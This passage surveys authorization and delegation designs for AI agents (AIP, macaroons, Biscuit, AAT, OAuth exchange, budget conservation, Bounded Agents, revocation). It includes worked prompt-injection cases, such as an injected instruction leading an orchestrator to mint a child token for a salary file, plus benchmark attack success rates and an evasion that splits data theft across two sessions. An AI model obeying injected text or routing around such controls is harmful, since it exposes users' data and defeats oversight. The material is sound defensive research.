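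In AIP's main example, a person asks an orchestrating agent to research a topic. The person's system signs an authority block that permits searching and email, limits spending to $5, allows at most three delegations and expires after 30 minutes. The orchestrating agent adds a block for a specialist agent that permits only searching, lowers the spending limit to $1 and gives a reason, "research query: climate policy trends". When the specialist calls a search tool, the tool's server obtains the public key of the person's system and checks the signatures, the tool, the number of delegations and the expiry. The specialist can then add a completion block with the cost and a hash of the result, so that one token records both the authorisation and the outcome.

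The agents write the record themselves, and by default nobody checks that the reason is true or that the result is correct. Prakash allows the delegating agent or an outside party to sign a confirmation of the result, but does not require it. The spending ceiling applies to each token and does not track what the agents have already spent.

Prakash prefers Biscuit partly because anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, a point on which Birgisson and colleagues agree. He also objects that caveats are "simple key-value predicates" and cannot express time limits, budgets or limits on a tool's parameters. He is wrong about time and parameters. The original paper's examples include an expiry time, a set of permitted operations and a range of data blocks from 100 to 500, and Birgisson and colleagues expect most macaroons to restrict both the time and the arguments of a request. A service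 could also define a caveat that caps the amount of one payment.

Biscuit has the advantage of supplying a language for conditions, while macaroons leave each service to invent one. But a common language was not enough for *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026). Prakash submitted the first version in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. Programmers who followed it wrote the same permission in different Datalog, and their programs diverged. Prakash's revised version, dated 19 August, specifies the exact text that each program must produce for the basic conditions. It is still an individual submission, which anyone can make, and not an adopted standard.

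### When a child lists more than its parent

In the March paper, Prakash wrote that a block with broader permissions than its parent fails verification, because Biscuit rejects any fact that contradicts an earlier restriction. The email example shows that Biscuit does not work this way, and Prakash corrects the mistake in the August specification. The signatures prove that successive holders added the blocks in order, but not that each block's permissions are narrower than those of the one before. A verifier must therefore compare each block's list of tools with its parent's and reject the whole token if the child's list is not a subset. It must make similar comparisons for expiry times, spending limits and permitted domains.

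Under the August rules, a server would refuse the token that lists searching and email, even for a search. Agent Identity Protocol's software documentation also describes a component that checks attenuation as well as signatures before it forwards a request. If a verifier runs Biscuit's checks correctly, this extra comparison does not change whether the helper can send email, but it does expose the attempt, which may indicate a faulty or manipulated agent. A plain Biscuit verifier would let the helper keep searching, and the attempt might go unnoticed.

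The comparison matters more when a program does not use Biscuit's checks as intended. ardurai's *ADR-017* (2026), a design record from a project that builds on Biscuit, describes a fault that reviewers found in April. The project stored its permitted tools as facts, which its own code read block by block. If a later block contained any facts about permitted tools, the code replaced the parent's list with them. If the parent allowed only searching and browsing, a child could list email and receive permission to send it, and every signature would still have been valid. Biscuit guarantees intersection by running all the checks together, and the project's code bypassed that process.

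Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *InterSAGE*. They group AIP with designs that depend on evaluating rules at each call, and worry that a misconfigured policy engine could widen an agent's permissions unnoticed. They propose signing limits into the credential when it is issued. The fault at ardurai shows that the worry is reasonable, though a signed limit also protects nothing unless the verifier's code reads it correctly. Lists of tools are easy to compare, but limits on a tool's arguments need a fuller subsumption check.

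### What AIP costs, and what its attack tests can show

Prakash measured Python and Rust versions of AIP on a single Apple laptop chip. A token with no delegations took 444 bytes in Python and 520 in Rust. The first delegation added slightly more than later ones, which each added 340 to 380 bytes. After five delegations the token was under 2.5 kilobytes, well within the usual limit for web request headers. Verifying it took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust, averaged over 100 runs.

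He then timed a complete job in which an orchestrating agent delegated to a specialist, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The job took 2,749 milliseconds on average over ten runs. AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086%, and the model's computation took nearly all the rest. Verification averaged 1.46 milliseconds, about two to three times as long as in the isolated test of a longer chain, so the claim that it stays under a millisecond applies only to the isolated tests. The difference hardly matters to an agent that waits more than a second for each model response.

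Ten runs on one machine are weak evidence of how AIP would perform in a busy service with verifiers in different countries. Fetching an issuer's public key over the internet could easily take longer than all of AIP's cryptography. A server can keep the key for later requests, but AIP's rules limit this to five minutes so that a replaced key does not stay in use. Still, the timings show that the computing time of public-key signatures, a strong argument against them in 2014, is no longer a good reason to give agents tokens that every verifier can forge.

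The security results need more caution. Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks. These were six cases, each repeated 100 times:

- calling the email tool with a token delegated for search
- delegating a second time when the token allowed one delegation
- using a token that had expired a minute earlier
- checking a token against an unrelated public key
- delegating with an empty reason
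- changing one character of a token

A verifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same token, so repetition adds almost nothing, and the result is closer to six out of six than to 600 out of 600. It shows that the software contains these six checks and that they work on simple inputs. The tests didn't include an attacker looking for mistakes in the code, so they can't be used to estimate how often AIP would stop one.

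Prakash also ran the same cases against ordinary JSON Web Tokens, a common signed format that holders cannot narrow. They stopped four of the six but missed the extra delegation and the empty reason. Both break rules that AIP introduced and the other format lacks, so the misses reflect a difference in features more than in resistance to attack. An agent can also satisfy the rule about reasons while hiding its purpose, because the verifier will accept a word like "research" in the field. Prakash leaves a comparison with a real OAuth system to future work.

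In a separate set of 100 tests, Prakash tried to add tools, raise spending ceilings and extend expiry times, and both versions of the software rejected every attempt. In August he replaced the rule for spending ceilings because the old one could not make the intended comparison. Depending on the verifier, the old rule either refused valid tokens or allowed any amount. Because the tests counted only rejections, a rule that also refused valid tokens could still get a perfect score.

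None of the tests covered a stolen token. Macaroons, Biscuit tokens and AIP tokens are all bearer tokens in their basic form. The August specification makes this explicit and forbids programmers to describe AIP's verification as proof of who is presenting the token. Prakash leaves proof of possession to other standards. He also excludes misuse of granted permissions from the protocol's scope, so AIP does not stop a prompt injection that stays within those permissions.

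## Attenuating Authorization Tokens: narrowing tools and their arguments

AIP's verifier can compare a child's list of tools with its parent's, but anyone who copies an AIP token can use it, and limits on a tool's arguments are harder to compare than lists of names. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes the Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) to address both problems. An AAT is a signed token that lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to each one. An agent that holds an AAT can make a narrower one for another agent without contacting the issuer. To use an AAT, an agent must sign each request with the private key that goes with the token.

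AAT is a proposal from one company, Tenuo, which employs Niyikiza and wrote the only implementation the draft lists. Niyikiza submitted the first version to the IETF on 16 March 2026 and version 01 on 15 June. Like AIP, the draft is still an individual submission. It expires on 17 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces it.

AAT also has competitors. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of delegations inside ordinary OAuth tokens. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts a chain of narrowing links in a web request header. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a September draft in the IETF's collection, takes much the same approach as AAT, with the stated aim of converging with it.

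### Asking a server for a narrower token

In OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token after a person approves a program's request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "profile" or "orders".

Token exchange, an addition to OAuth from January 2020, lets a program swap one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, give the example of a service that receives a user's token and has to call a second service to answer the request:

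1. The service sends the user's token to the authorization server and names the second service.
2. The server validates the token, normally checks which program sent it, and applies its own policy.
3. The server issues a new token for use at the second service. In the example it lasts one minute.

An orchestrating agent could obtain a token for its helper in the same way and ask for fewer scopes. Every delegation then goes through the server, which can refuse it. But each one needs a round trip, and none can happen while the server is down.

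The second service also has to trust the server to have narrowed the permissions, because it cannot check. Jones and colleagues leave the new token's permissions to the server's policy, and the exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The new token can name the earlier programs in the chain, but a service must ignore those names when it decides on access. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that a program can therefore receive scopes that an intermediary in the chain never had. The server's policy can allow or prevent this.

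Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent may think of a step that nobody listed. An AAT's contents are fixed too, but it has the advantage that an agent can make a suitable token for a helper when it needs one, provided the agent's own token covers the step.

It is also easier to cancel a whole chain of tokens immediately when one server has issued all of them. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft in the IETF's collection, builds on token exchange and includes this kind of cancellation.

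*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth so that a service can tell that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. It uses three tokens. An ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token describes the agent and may list its limitations. The person signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set limits and an expiry time.

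South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. If a user writes that an agent may use the "projectAlpha" directories but not the financial folders, a language model translates the instruction into structured rules, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues prefer limits on resources over limits on tasks, because a program can list directories and databases more easily than everything that counts as drafting a report.

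This design establishes who authorised an agent, whereas AAT assumes that identity and consent are already settled and limits tools and their arguments as agents delegate to one another.

### One root token and two children

Niyikiza's example starts with a root token that permits reading two quarterly reports and searching an index. Suppose an orchestrating agent receives this token and, two minutes later, makes a child token for a helper that needs only one of the reports.

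| | Root token | Child token |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The authorization server | The orchestrating agent |
| Whose public key it contains | The orchestrating agent's | The helper's |
| `read_file` | `path` must be `/data/q3-report.pdf` or `/data/q4-report.pdf` | `path` must be `/data/q3-report.pdf` |
| `search_index` | Any arguments | Not permitted |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
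| Delegations so far | 0, with a maximum of 3 | 1, with a maximum of 3 |

The helper sends both tokens with its request. The enforcement point needs only the server's public key to check them, because each token contains the key for checking the next.

Now suppose an injected instruction leads the orchestrating agent to make a different child. Its `read_file` entry lists `/data/q3-report.pdf` and `/data/salaries.pdf`. The agent can write this token and sign it with its genuine key. The helper asks for the salary file, and the enforcement point works through the chain:

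1. Both tokens are within the size limit, and their identifiers differ.
2. The root's signature matches the server's public key, and the root has not expired.
3. The child's signature matches the orchestrating agent's public key, which the enforcement point reads from the root.
4. The number of delegations has risen from 0 to 1, and the child expires before the root.
5. The child's only tool is `read_file`, which the root also permits.
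6. Both tokens limit the argument `path` and no other argument of `read_file`.
7. The child's list of paths includes `/data/salaries.pdf`, which is not on the root's list. The enforcement point rejects the chain.

The enforcement point refuses this chain before comparing the requested file with either token, so it would have refused even if the helper had asked for the third-quarter report.

With the same mistake, a Biscuit verifier would still let the helper read only the third-quarter report, because it tests the request against the checks in every block. An AAT enforcement point tests the request only against the last token in the chain. If it skipped step 7, it would release the salary file, because the last token permits it. Niyikiza acknowledges that an enforcement point that gets this comparison wrong provides no containment.

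This makes AAT somewhat simpler, because the last token in a valid chain specifies everything its holder may do, and nobody has to run a logic program or combine several blocks to find out. The draft does not require testing each request against all the earlier tokens too, but a cautious programmer could do so to limit the damage from a faulty comparison.

### Six rules for a valid chain

Niyikiza sets out six invariants, and the enforcement point must reject a chain that breaks any of them:

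1. The holder of the parent token signs the child.
2. The number of delegations rises by exactly one at each step and never passes the maximum. A holder can lower the maximum for later agents but cannot raise it.
3. A child cannot expire after its parent.
4. The child's tools and argument limits fit within the parent's.
5. The child contains a hash of its parent.
6. Whoever presents the chain signs the request with the private key that matches the last token.

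The hash ties a child token to the parent it was made from, whereas the signature shows only who made the child. An agent may hold two tokens, A and B, for two tasks with similar permissions and the same key. Without the hash, if the agent made a child from A, somebody could present that child with B, and every other check might pass. The helper would gain no permission that B lacks, but the records would show the action under the wrong task, and an approval or cancellation that applied to A would no longer count.

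The cap on delegations limits how many agents the enforcement point has to trust. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can choose restrictions that suit an attacker without breaking any rule, for example by restricting a helper to a folder of misleading documents. Niyikiza also warns against setting the cap too low, because an agent that cannot delegate properly is more likely to reuse a broad token.

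The agent has to send every token in the chain, and a single token usually takes 1 to 4 kilobytes. Two or more tokens often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web servers accept in a header, so Niyikiza recommends putting the chain in the request body. AIP's tokens are smaller and fit in a header.

### Comparing one limit with another

To apply the fourth invariant, the enforcement point carries out a subsumption check on each argument. A child's limit fits within its parent's if

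for every value v, child accepts v ⇒ parent accepts v

A program cannot try every possible value, so Niyikiza gives a rule for each type of limit. The rules work like this:

| Parent's limit | A child that passes | A child that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | Exactly 50 | Exactly 60 |
| From 0 to 100 | From 10 to 50, or exactly 30 | At least 10, with no maximum |
| One of `pdf`, `csv` | Exactly `csv` | One of `pdf`, `docx` |
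| Anything except `secret.txt` | Anything except `secret.txt` and `pay.txt` | Anything except `pay.txt` |
| A list drawn only from Ann, Bob and Carol | A list drawn only from Ann and Bob | A list drawn only from Ann and Dan |
| A list that includes Ann | A list that includes Ann and Bob | A list that includes Bob |
| Any value | Any of the limits above | |

A child token also cannot include an end point that its parent's range excludes. If the parent permits only amounts below 100, the child cannot permit 100.

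Limits can contain other limits. An "any" limit accepts a value if at least one of its clauses does. A child may drop clauses but may not add clauses that go beyond the parent's. If the parent accepts `pdf`, `csv` or `xlsx`, a child may accept `pdf` or `csv`, but not `pdf` or `docx`.

A value meets an "all" limit only if it meets every clause, so here a child may add clauses but not drop them. For each of the parent's clauses, the child needs a separate clause that is at least as strict. Suppose the parent's clauses are "at most 100" and "at most 50", and the child's are "at most 40" and "at most 80". A program might pair "at most 100" with the first clause that fits, "at most 40". That would leave only "at most 80" to pair with "at most 50", and this pairing fails. Niyikiza requires the program to go back and try the other pairing. The child then passes, because "at most 80" fits within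 "at most 100" and "at most 40" fits within "at most 50".

Niyikiza calls this set of comparison rules novel and has not finished verifying it. An automated search for counterexamples found none with up to eight constraints and eight values. It would probably have exposed an obvious mistake in the rules for lists, but it does not rule out counterexamples in larger cases. It also cannot show that other companies' programmers will apply the rules correctly, and Niyikiza urges them to test every combination of parent and child types.

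### Tools with no listed limits

In the root token, the entry for `search_index` is empty, which permits any arguments. The entry for `read_file` limits `path`. Once a tool has one limit, the enforcement point refuses any argument that the entry does not list and any call that omits a listed argument.

The reason is that a limit shows which arguments the issuer has considered. Suppose the file tool also accepts an argument called `save_copy_to`. An issuer who limited only `path` may not have known that the tool can write files. The rule blocks `save_copy_to` until somebody adds it to the token. To leave an argument unrestricted, the issuer can list it with a wildcard, which accepts any value.

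With the basic types, a limited argument cannot be optional. If a token limits a search to 100 results, every call has to include a number of results, even if the tool has a sensible default.

An empty entry gives the broadest permission a token can grant for a tool. A programmer might assume that it means no access, or a bug might drop the limits when a token is built. Either mistake would let the token's holder call the tool with any argument, including any that the tool's makers add later. To forbid a tool, the issuer has to leave its name out of the token.

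The same rule affects delegation. Suppose a parent token constrains the `query` and `limit` arguments of a search tool. A child token that listed only `query` would permit only calls without `limit`, none of which the parent permits. A child that added `language` would permit only calls with `language`, which the parent does not permit either. A child must therefore list exactly the same arguments as its parent. If the parent's entry is empty, the child may add any constraints, such as allowing only queries about public filings and at most 100 results.

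### File paths, and safe tokens that fail

Niyikiza leaves file paths out of the basic set of limits because checking a path takes more than comparing text. Suppose a token permits files under `/data`, and the enforcement point only checks that the requested path starts with those characters. The path `/data/../etc/passwd` passes, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the tool opens the computer's list of user accounts. The path `/data-private/pay.csv` passes too, although it is in a different folder.

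To prevent this, the program has to normalise the path before checking it. It resolves every `.` and `..`, removes repeated slashes and compares whole folder names. The first path then becomes `/etc/passwd`, and the second begins with the folder `data-private` instead of `data`. A program also has to normalise both paths when comparing a child's limit with its parent's.

A Unix file in `/data` can be a symbolic link, which sends any program that opens it to another location. Normalising the text of the path does not reveal the link, so the enforcement point can approve the path and the tool will then follow the link. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for turning an approved argument into the right resource.

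Anyone who adds a new type of limit must publish a procedure for comparing two limits of that type. The procedure must be decidable, meaning it always finishes. It must never accept a child that permits more than its parent, and two programs that follow it must always reach the same answer. If a limit could be any program, no procedure could decide every comparison, and an attacker might send a chain that kept the enforcement point busy forever.

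The procedure may, however, refuse a child that is in fact safe. Refusing a safe child blocks some work, whereas accepting a wider one breaks the guarantee. Even the basic rules refuse some safe children:

- The parent permits any file except `secret.txt`, and the child permits exactly `report.txt`. The rules do not cover an exact value under an exclusion, so the child fails.
- The parent permits exactly one report, and the child has a list that contains only that report. The two mean the same, but the rules do not cover a list under an exact value.
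- The parent requires an amount to be at least 10 and at most 100, as two clauses of an "all" limit. The child has one clause, from 10 to 50. It fails because one clause cannot match two, though it would pass if the child contained the same clause twice.

A programmer who knows the rules can easily avoid these problems, but others may give up and copy the parent token's limits into the child unchanged, which passes validation but doesn't narrow the child's permissions.

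### Parent tokens that stay valid

Niyikiza announced version 01 on the OAuth mailing list, and Neil Madden replied that it seemed to lack the backtracking resistance of macaroons. Someone who receives a restricted macaroon does not get the tag of the broader one. In AAT, the helper has to send the whole chain with each request, so it has a copy of the root token, which still works. Madden asked what would stop the helper from replaying it.

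In the example, the helper cannot use the root token to get the fourth-quarter report. If it presents the root by itself, the enforcement point requires a signature from the orchestrating agent's key, which the helper does not have. If it writes itself a new child of the root that permits both reports, it cannot sign that child, because only the orchestrating agent's key can sign a child of the root.

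Niki Niyikiza (2026) gave essentially this answer. Every token in the chain names its holder's key, so a copy is useless to anyone else. Niyikiza keeps parent tokens valid on purpose, because an orchestrating agent often makes several narrow tokens for different helpers and still has its own work to do. Niyikiza agreed that AAT lacks the backtracking resistance of macaroons and promised to add a comparison to the draft. Version 01, dated the same day as Madden's message, does not contain the comparison.

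Madden had also asked why Niyikiza did not use macaroons. Niyikiza wants tokens that work across companies, where the enforcement point should not need a shared secret or a call back to the issuer.

Proof of possession answers the objection as long as each agent has its own key. Suppose the orchestrating agent and its helper run inside one program and share a key. The helper's token permits one report, but the helper also has the root token and the shared key, so it can present the root token alone, read both reports and search the index. A helper that had received only a restricted macaroon could not do this. Niyikiza assumes that agents do not share keys, and recommends different keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but the enforcement point does not check whether they do. A system that starts its helpers inside the same program would need another way to keep their keys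 separate.

An attacker could also copy a signed request and send it again. The signature covers the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a random identifier, so the attacker cannot reuse it to request a different file. The recommended rule accepts requests timestamped within 30 seconds of the enforcement point's clock in either direction, so a copy stays usable for about a minute. During that time, a repeated request could pay an invoice twice, though reading a report again would do no harm.

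For payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, the enforcement point must therefore store the identifiers it has already accepted. If several enforcement points accept the same chain, they must share this record or require each request to name the enforcement point it is meant for. Niyikiza's claim that enforcement points can work offline holds for checking the chain, but they may need to communicate to prevent a repeated payment.

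### Steering an agent within its token

Tallam claims that attenuation "forecloses the classical Confused Deputy problem". In Tallam's architecture, an agent's permissions are the intersection of the permissions of everyone in its delegation chain:

permissions(chain) = permissions(c₀) ∩ permissions(c₁) ∩ … ∩ permissions(cₙ)

An agent therefore cannot do anything for a caller that the caller could not do alone.

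Tallam's rule would have prevented the accident with Hardy's compiler, because the user had no right to write to the billing file and so the compiler could not have written to it while working for that user. But the user had no right to write to the statistics file either, so with only the intersection of the user's rights and its own, the compiler could not have recorded its statistics. It would need a separate credential for that file and a way to use the right credential for each write, which Hardy's capabilities provide and attenuation alone does not.

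Tallam's argument is harder to apply to prompt injection because the attacker has no credential in the chain that could narrow permissions. In the earlier mailbox example, the attacker is the stranger who wrote the malicious email. The user and the agent are both allowed to read messages and send invoices, so intersecting their permissions removes neither right.

Tallam's list of threats includes a series of permitted calls with a forbidden result, such as reading an internal document and then sending it outside the company. To stop this, Tallam relies on a record of the agent's actions in the session and a check of its plan. The claim about confused deputies therefore applies to a caller inside the chain who tries to borrow someone else's authority, not to injected text.

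Niyikiza writes more cautiously that a token can tie an agent to the resource its task concerns, but that an agent whose token covers more than one resource "can still be steered within its scope". Suppose the orchestrating agent uses the root token to summarise the third-quarter report, and the report contains a hidden instruction to include fourth-quarter figures. The root token permits both files, so the enforcement point lets the agent read them. The helper with the child token could read only the third-quarter report, even if it tried to follow the instruction.

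Niyikiza advises making the last token as narrow as the task allows. This works well when the orchestrating agent knows which file the helper needs, but less well for a task such as finding which of 500 reports mentions a lawsuit, because the helper has to be able to read all of them. If injected text has already influenced the orchestrating agent, the narrow token it makes may name the wrong file.

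### Threats the draft leaves open

As in any delegation chain, narrowing gives little protection if the root issuer grants too much or its signing key is stolen. Niyikiza also assumes that the enforcement point has not been compromised and carries out every check, since otherwise it could accept anything.

Anyone who steals an agent's private key can use the full authority of its token until the token expires, because the draft leaves revocation to other documents. Niyikiza therefore recommends short lifetimes, and notes that a 24-hour token gives its holder a full day of authority even if it lists few tools. An attacker who extracts a model's weights or instructions may learn how to manipulate it, and AAT does not prevent this.

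AAT also does not restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. Niyikiza suggests rate limits, audit logs and monitoring of the agent's behaviour. Without them, an agent whose token permits payments of up to $50 can make a hundred such payments in a row, and the enforcement point will approve each one.

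## AgentCap and Bounded Agents: spending, sequences and revocation

An enforcement point can approve a hundred $50 payments in a row and still be following its rules, because it compares each request with a token whose contents were fixed when it was signed. The token cannot show what its holder has spent since then, what other agents have done with similar tokens, or whether the user has cancelled the job. To take any of these into account, a program has to keep a record outside the token, where the enforcement point can reach it.

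Suppose an orchestrating agent holds a token with a spending ceiling of 500 cents. It creates ten helpers and gives each a token with a ceiling of 100 cents. Each child token is valid because its ceiling is below 500 cents. Even if every helper stays within its ceiling, together they can spend 1,000 cents, twice what the user allowed. The Agent Identity Protocol's budgets are ceilings of this kind, and Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to track total spending.

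The subset rule works for a permission such as reading a file, because giving two agents the same permission does not enlarge the set of permitted actions. But if two agents are each given the same one-dollar budget, they can spend two dollars in total. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, therefore treat narrowing permissions and conserving a budget as separate problems.

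In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from public bug reports on agent software between 2023 and 2026. Khan was looking for overruns, so the number does not show how common they are. Eleven of the cases involved a fault in how parallel agents share a budget. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents exceeded their budget in all 30 runs, but they never did so in 30 runs with a counter that the code locked during each update.

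### Write skew

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent sees only its own spending:

1. A compares $45,000 with the budget and spends it.
2. At the same moment, B compares $60,000 with the budget and spends it.
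3. The two agents have now spent $105,000.

Database researchers call this write skew. Two programs each make a change that would be fine by itself, but together the changes break a rule that covers both. Neither program overwrites the other's entry, so a check for conflicting edits misses the problem. Write skew cannot happen if agents work one after another and each sees what the previous one did, but then they lose the speed of working in parallel.

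### Three ways to keep a total

One remedy is a shared counter. *FactGate* (2026), a design for a gateway that limits how much data an agent's task may expose, records the exposure of a parent task and all its descendants in a single ledger. Each update is atomic, meaning that no other request can change the ledger partway through. A shared counter would let the ten helpers spend 500 cents between them, and the gateway would refuse the next payment. *FactGate* is stricter because it compares the whole family's total with the ceiling of the task making the request, so ten helpers with ceilings of 100 cents each could spend only 100 cents between them.

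Another remedy is to divide the budget when an agent delegates work. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a programming library for agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's. An orchestrating agent with 500 cents that gives 100 to each of five helpers has nothing left for a sixth. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar system that lends the child part of its parent's allowance. If the child requests too much, the system refuses the request rather than reducing it to an amount that fits. An early version of the *Concordat* library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 500 cents could give a child −100 and end up with 600. Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that spends a budget after giving it away.

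Sterling prefers a central approver, called a meta-agent, that uses ordinary code to check each proposal against a list of rules. If A's $45,000 proposal arrives first, the meta-agent approves it. It then rejects B's $60,000 proposal because the total would be $105,000, and records the reason. It can also enforce rules unrelated to totals. Sterling proves that the rules hold after every approved change, but still recommends a separate monitoring layer because real software has bugs.

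| Remedy | Delay | Idle funds | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | Every payment waits for the counter | Few | Agents that cannot reach the counter must stop |
| Divided budget | None while an agent has funds | Whatever the other agents hold and do not need | Each agent can still spend its own share |
| Central approver | Every proposal waits for a decision | Few | Agents that cannot reach the approver must stop |

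A shared counter suits agents that run in one data centre, where checking it adds little delay. If agents may lose contact with each other, it is better to divide the budget among them, provided someone can estimate how much each will need.

Such estimates can be inaccurate even for a single call to a model, because nobody knows the length of the answer beforehand. Khan's default method set aside an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, and a median of 2.5 times. Measuring the input with the provider's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into billable units, brought the reserve close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Khan's method does not reliably cap the cost of reasoning models, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover.

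Zhu and Wang prove that every design must choose between idle funds and availability. Suppose one dollar remains, no agent has an exclusive claim to it, and the connection between agents A and B fails. If agents must always be able to spend available money, each has to approve a request it receives, because as far as it can tell, the other has received none. If both receive requests, they spend two dollars. Assigning the dollar to A beforehand prevents this overspending, but B must then refuse its request even if A never uses the dollar.

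Taking money back from an agent that seems to have failed can also break the total. Zhu and Wang give the example of a job that permits two payments, one by A and one by B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but no reply arrives.
3. The controlling program assumes that A has failed and makes A's payment available again.
4. B uses it.
5. A's original payment, which was only slow, goes through. The agents have made three payments.

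Zhu and Wang address this by keeping the money in reserve until the payment service confirms that the payment has gone through or never will. Waiting longer before step 3 would not solve the problem, because a request that never arrived looks the same from outside as a payment whose confirmation is late. If the service never answers, the money stays locked. In their tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, spending stayed within the limit. The experiments were small, with two processes and a lightweight database, and the guarantee holds only if the agents have no other way to pay.

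### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden result

Tallam warns that an agent permitted to read internal documents and to send email can leak a document by combining the two actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, August 2026) presents a design called the Agentic Principal Chain that blocks such combinations.

Its enforcement point keeps a history of each session, meaning one delegated job and all the agents working on it. Every tool belongs to a class of action, such as "read", "write" or "send outside", and the company lists pairs of classes that may not occur in the same session. When an agent asks to send an email outside, the enforcement point looks for a read in the history and refuses the request if it finds one. A helper cannot escape the rule, because a child inherits its parent's bans and can only gain more:

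bans(child) = bans(parent) ∪ any new bans

An agent could also steal data in more steps, by reading a document, writing its contents to another file and sending that file through an internal channel. A ban on combining reading with internal sending would stop colleagues' agents from sharing ordinary documents. Muruaga therefore also allows bans on longer sequences. The enforcement point blocks any action that would complete a banned sequence, even if the agent has done other things between the steps.

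Muruaga proves that approved actions cannot add up to a forbidden outcome if two conditions hold. The list must include at least one necessary pair for every such outcome, and the enforcement point must decide on requests one at a time. If it decided several at once, write skew could return, because one agent could ask to read just as another asked to send, with neither action yet in the history.

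The enforcement point also requires human approval for high-impact actions, blocks actions if it cannot write to the audit log, and compares each action with the task the user declared at the start. It tracks budgets too. A child's usage count starts at its parent's current total, so an agent cannot restore a budget by delegating. However, Muruaga's proof about budgets covers a single delegation chain and does not by itself limit the combined spending of ten siblings.

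Muruaga tested the design on three public benchmarks. One of them, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools. A program gave the enforcement point a session history and the attacker's next call without running a model, so every attack counted as a success if there was no defence. The enforcement point blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list of bans. Of the 510 attempts to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded because they needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take.

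The enforcement point blocked 340 of the 400 attack tools in Agent Security Bench. The other 60 were data-export tools that the test had misclassified as "write" instead of "send outside". The design therefore depends on classifying tools correctly as well as on the list of bans.

The third benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken control of the model, for 609 pairs of task and attack:

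| Attack | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendars | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, because the list of banned combinations did not include reading and deleting.

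These checks also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of task and attack, the completion rate for users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points for agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. In banking, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without such approvals. One likely reason is that a ban on a pair of actions blocks an email whether or not it contains anything from the document. A user can lift a ban by declaring a task that needs both actions, but then the ban no longer protects that session.

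Muruaga wrote separate rules for each benchmark setting, so the 0% result shows that the enforcement point applies its rules reliably, but not that a company would think of every rule it needs. Muruaga also designed 24 attacks with full knowledge of the system. One succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, whose history was empty.

### Revocation in minutes and in calls

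Suppose a user issues a 30-minute token and cancels it after five minutes because the agent is behaving strangely. An enforcement point that checks tokens offline, looking only at signatures and expiry times, will still accept the token for another 25 minutes. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 15,000 calls in that time. The AAT draft leaves revocation to other documents, so it has this gap unless a company adds its own way to cancel tokens.

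Cancelling an agent's access also has to cancel its helpers' access. If agents create child tokens offline, the issuer may have no list of them. When each request carries the whole chain of tokens, an enforcement point that is notified of the parent's cancellation can reject all its descendants. A server that issues each child as a separate token has to track and cancel every one.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the delay in calls, because a minute gives an agent time for far more actions than a person. The paper simulates an agent that makes 100 calls in each step of simulated time and compares four ways to end its access:

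| Method | Calls after cancellation |
|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| The agent checks with the issuer every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| The issuer sends out a cancellation, which takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| The agent must renew its token after every 50 calls | 50 |

The results follow directly from the settings (for example, 100 × 60 = 6,000), so they are not evidence about real networks. The advantage of a call limit also depends on the agent's speed. In a simulation of slower banking agents, the call limit allowed about 32 unauthorised actions on average, more than the 30 that simple expiry allowed.

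Renewing a token after every 50 calls adds 2% more requests, and renewing after every 10 adds 10%. A program other than the agent has to count the calls, since a compromised agent could misreport them. If several enforcement points accept the same token, they need a shared counter, which has the same drawbacks as a shared budget. Parakhin adds that an attacker could choose the 50 most damaging calls, and that cancelling a token does not remove what the agent has already read.

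### AgentCap: checking every token in the chain

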